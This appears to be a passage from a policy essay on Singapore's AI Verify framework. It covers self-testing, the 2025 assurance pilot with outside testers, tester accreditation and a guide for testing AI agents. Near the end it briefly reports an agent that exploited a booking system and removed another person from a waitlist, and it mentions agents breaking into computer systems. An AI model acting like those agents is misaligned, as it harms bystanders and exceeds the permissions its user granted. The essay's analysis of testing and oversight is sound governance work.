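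Anup Kumar of IBM told the same audience that his team had an evaluation report within the first 15 minutes. He was describing how fast the software ran on a supported model once his data scientists had deployed it, whereas X0PA's two weeks and the airline's longer effort included the time spent understanding the framework and preparing for the tests. He too wanted the toolkit to support more kinds of model.

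IBM tried AI Verify on credit risk. Its feedback in AI Verify Foundation's *IBM's Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify* was positive, but IBM called the science behind the tests "nascent" and wanted international help with all three kinds of technical test. This supports the claim by AI Verify's makers that it was too early to write the tests into law. It also means a company should not rely too heavily on a good result.

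Together, these accounts are fair evidence that skilled teams could use the toolkit on the models it supported, and that the framework was useful even when the software was not. They are much weaker evidence that AI Verify made systems safer. To show that, a company would need to report a fault that the tests found, how it responded, and how the system performed afterwards. None of the accounts from Singapore Airlines, X0PA, IBM or UBS includes all three.

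There is even less evidence on public trust, which was the minister's main reason for the project. Everyone who praised AI Verify in these accounts worked for an organisation that had used it or helped with it. The Future of Privacy Forum argued in 2023 that AI Verify needed wider adoption to succeed, and that this depended on low cost, proof of its value, and relevance to foreign rules. IMDA addressed the cost that June by releasing the code under an open-source licence. Proof of value would have to come partly from the people who receive the reports. X0PA's clients could have said whether a report changed their minds about its software, but the Foundation published only X0PA's account.

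## What self-testing cannot show

IMDA and PDPC gave three caveats about AI Verify when they invited companies to join the pilot in 2022. According to *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, AI Verify does not define ethical standards, "is not a guarantee" that a tested system is safe or free of bias, and relies on companies to test their own systems.

The first caveat is easy to underrate. Suppose a lender declares that its model approves qualified women at 75% of the rate for qualified men, and the test confirms that figure. The lender has shown that its claim is true, but AI Verify does not determine whether the gap is acceptable. The agencies presented the third caveat as a benefit and expected outside testing to follow, but it also causes most of the design's problems.

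### Four objections and their replies

Most of these objections are inferences from how AI Verify works. In 2023, the Future of Privacy Forum described many of the design features behind them without presenting them as faults.

The company chooses the system to test, the fairness metric, the benchmark and the sensitive attributes, such as gender or race. If a lender leaves out age, the fairness test won't compare older applicants with younger ones. The company does usually know best which errors matter in its business, and a process check covers whether its choice of attributes fits the law and its own values. A large company can also give the job to people who did not build the model, such as the validation staff at UBS. But none of this stops a company with one good model and one bad one from testing only the good one and showing everybody the report.

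A company can document a practice without following it. An employer's written policy might require a human to review every rejected job applicant, while the reviewer clicks "confirm" 300 times a day. The employer would still answer "Yes" in the process check. A written policy does give staff and regulators something to hold the company to, and writing one can expose gaps, as Singapore Airlines found. The process checks are therefore useful to companies that want to improve, but they are weak evidence about the rest.

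Companies do not have to run the tests or publish bad results. If 20 out of 100 companies test their systems, and eight of those find a serious problem but keep quiet, the public sees 12 good reports and cannot tell the eight from the 80 that never tested. An audience member at the 2024 panel that Ong moderated raised a similar worry about voluntary benchmarks and bad actors.

Market pressure could solve this if buyers expected a report from every supplier. They would treat a missing report as a warning, and any company with a decent result would publish it to avoid suspicion. But that only works once testing is common. Low take-up is therefore a more serious problem than it looks, because when few companies use a voluntary scheme, buyers have no reason to be suspicious of a company that doesn't publish a report.

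See Jinli Jean, a member of parliament, asked in 2023 how the government would ensure that companies built around AI, such as platform companies, joined the AI Verify Foundation, and whether consumers would get a channel for reporting irresponsible uses. MCI (2023), the communications ministry, replied that AI Verify was voluntary and that technical standards for responsible AI were still "nascent". It directed complaints to existing bodies, such as the Ministry of Manpower for discrimination at work. It also suggested that unions could use AI Verify when they discuss AI with employers. That is sensible because a union can press for a report in a way that a single job applicant can't, but the employer could still refuse.

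A report with no pass mark is hard for outsiders to use. A business partner without a data scientist may not know whether a 20-point gap in approval rates is alarming or normal. But a bad threshold could also do harm, because companies would aim for it and stop there. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, IMDA intended to collect thresholds for particular uses and add them to the framework later. That plan is a weaker defence of the missing pass mark now that the framework has dropped thresholds.

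### The gap that generative AI opened

ChatGPT came out six months after AI Verify's launch, and the toolkit could not test it. Adding software support would not have been enough, because AI Verify's fairness test needs a correct answer for each case and a chatbot produces free text. Two good summaries of the same document may have few words in common, so a tester has no single correct answer to compare them with and first has to decide what a good answer would be.

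Singapore responded with new tools alongside the existing toolkit. In October 2023 the Foundation published plans for a Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, with a draft catalogue of ways to evaluate large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. In the sandbox, model developers, application developers and outside testers could work out methods together. Project Moonshot, a tool for testing LLMs and the applications that use them, followed in 2024.

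Moonshot can now run the tests in IMDA's voluntary guidelines for LLM applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows the procedure. The user selects an application or model, enters a key that gives Moonshot access to it, and chooses a test. An early version of the guidelines covered four risks: hallucination (made-up answers), undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and prompts designed to trick the model. IMDA's later *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* covers five risks and adds advice on how to decide "what scores are good enough". That advice partly addresses the missing pass mark, though the company still has to make the decision.

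The original testing framework is also one of the documents that guide independent testers of generative AI and AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision), according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026).

### The 2025 pilot with outside testers

In February 2025, IMDA and the Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which reversed the central rule of 2022 by barring companies from testing applications they had built or deployed. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 organisations with generative AI applications worked with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Canada, Germany and Taiwan.

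Each application had to use at least one LLM or similar model, and had to be live or on its way to going live. The testers had to examine the whole application, not just the model inside it. A case from Changi General Hospital shows why this matters. The hospital's application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up checks for each patient. The obvious test was to compare its final output with a human expert's answer. The testing firm, Softserve, added two tests of the steps in between:

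- It compared the facts that the LLM had taken from the reports with the correct list of facts.
- It put those facts through the decision tree in the standard medical guideline, to find out which recommendation should follow from them.

If the final recommendation was wrong, these tests could help show whether the LLM had misread the reports or made a mistake later. Ordinary scripts could run both tests, so the hospital did not have to rely on one AI system to judge another.

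Human reviewers and LLM judges were the two most common ways to assess results in the pilot, each used in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases. (The report's text and table differ on which method had the higher count.) An LLM can judge thousands of answers cheaply, but the Foundation warned that it needs careful instructions and frequent comparison with human judgement. PwC, one of the testers, added that an LLM judge might be biased if it came from the same model family as the application being tested, although PwC had not seen this in its own work.

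Test data was the most common difficulty, arising in 13 of the 17 cases. Standard sets of test questions rarely suited a particular application, so testers often had to write or generate their own. Because teams spent so much time deciding what to test, most ran only a few hundred test cases.

A few hundred cases can find common faults but will usually miss rare ones. If a fault appears with probability *p* each time, and the test cases are independent, the chance that *n* cases reveal it at least once is

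$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 300 cases, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100 answers, a 26% chance for one that occurs once in 1,000, and a 3% chance for one that occurs once in 10,000. By the formula above, catching a one-in-10,000 fault with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote in the pilot report that about 10,000 would be enough, but that many give only a 63% chance. The correction strengthens his broader point that simply running more prompts is an impractical way to find rare faults.

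The pilot also tested the old argument that companies should test themselves to protect their secrets. Confidentiality, privacy or security limits caused problems in five cases, sometimes restricting testers' access to data or even to the application. Ten testers used their own software, which was difficult to install inside a client's network in the time available. But testers worked around these problems, for example by connecting to the application remotely or using anonymised data. Outside testing does create a confidentiality problem, as the makers of AI Verify argued, but the pilot suggests that companies can often manage it.

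IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results. They wanted to learn how people test these applications, and companies were probably more willing to take part if they didn't have to share their results. The report is therefore good evidence about testing methods but provides little evidence about how safe or reliable the 17 applications were.

The pilot then became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, including a hiring agent and a chatbot that gives children emotional support.

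### Accredited testers and a guide for agents

Companies that wanted an outside tester had no easy way to tell which firms were competent. Josephine Teo, by then minister for digital development and information, phrased their question as "who can I trust as a tester?" in Teo (2026), *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*. On 18 May 2026 she announced that the AI Verify Foundation would run a programme to accredit testing firms.

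AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the requirements for accreditation. The Foundation checks that a firm can perform the tests it offers, using guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for LLM applications. It also considers the firm's track record, finances and capacity to do the work, and wants a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must reapply.

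IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five accredited firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five were also testers in the 2025 pilot, so the programme has begun with firms the Foundation already knew. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), Ng said accreditation covers specific skills and does not mean that a firm can test every kind of AI system.

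The Foundation's caveats are much like those of 2022. Accreditation is "not a guarantee" that a system is completely safe. A test covers an agreed set of risks at one moment, so it does not cover later updates to the system. The organisation that hired the tester remains responsible for the risks it accepts.

On the same day, Ng announced a guide to testing AI agents, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. Organisations using the guide identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting the agent. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that the tests cover which tools and information an agent used, what it decided along the way, whether it stayed within its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked.

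Ng gives an example of why checking only the final result is not enough. Someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could count this as a success. The 2022 toolkit tested models this way, by examining their outputs, which is reasonable for a credit score but not for a system that can act on its own.

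### What outside testing has not solved

Outside testing partly answers the first objection. An independent firm has less reason to run a test carelessly, and an experienced one can argue with a client who chooses a convenient metric. But the client still has a lot of control. In the 2025 pilot, each deployer decided which risks mattered most, and some participants arranged their own pairings. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, a testing firm, said that accreditation lets firms like hers prove their independence. However, the criteria that the Foundation published before the October launch do not mention conflicts of interest, and a tester that depends on a client for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

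There has been almost no progress on the problem of company documents that don't match practice. The pilot's rules excluded checks on company processes, and the accreditation programme is for technical testing. An auditor could go through AI Verify's process checks and see whether staff follow the policies. The AI Verify Foundation's 2023 primer invited service providers to build AI Verify into their audits, but a company has to choose to hire an auditor.

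Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI with benchmarks and with deliberate attempts to make a system fail. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the standard is meant to make results more reproducible and comparable. If two suppliers tested their chatbots in the same way, a buyer could tell which did better, even without an official pass mark. But the certification bodies in the 2022 plan are still missing. The new programme accredits testers, but nobody in it certifies AI systems.

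None of these steps deals with companies that don't test or that hide a bad result. Testing with AI Verify was still voluntary in late 2026, as were the newer guides, and no general rule required a company to hire an accredited tester. In August, Cai Yinzhou, a member of parliament, asked whether the government would make requirements mandatory for high-consequence uses of AI. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), announced no change and referred Cai to its answer from July. There, MDDI (2026) had said that the need for regulation depends on how companies use AI, what harm it could do, and whether existing measures work. Existing laws still apply, and an employer that uses AI will have to follow the fair-hiring rules in the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act whether or not it has tested its software.

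Other jurisdictions have held back too. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed jurisdictions without a developer of the most advanced models. Outside the EU, they found none that legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

The government's position may be shifting after several incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems. In October 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told parliament that existing rules and guidelines cover agents but that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). In November, his colleague Jasmin Lau said that Singapore would promote common testing tools for agents when it chairs ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, in 2027 (AsiaOne,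 2026, *Who answers for AI agents?*).

Teo had gone further in September, when she said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation, though she did not announce one (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Airlines cannot opt out of safety inspections. Under a similar rule, developers of high-risk AI could not leave their systems untested, as they can when testing is voluntary.
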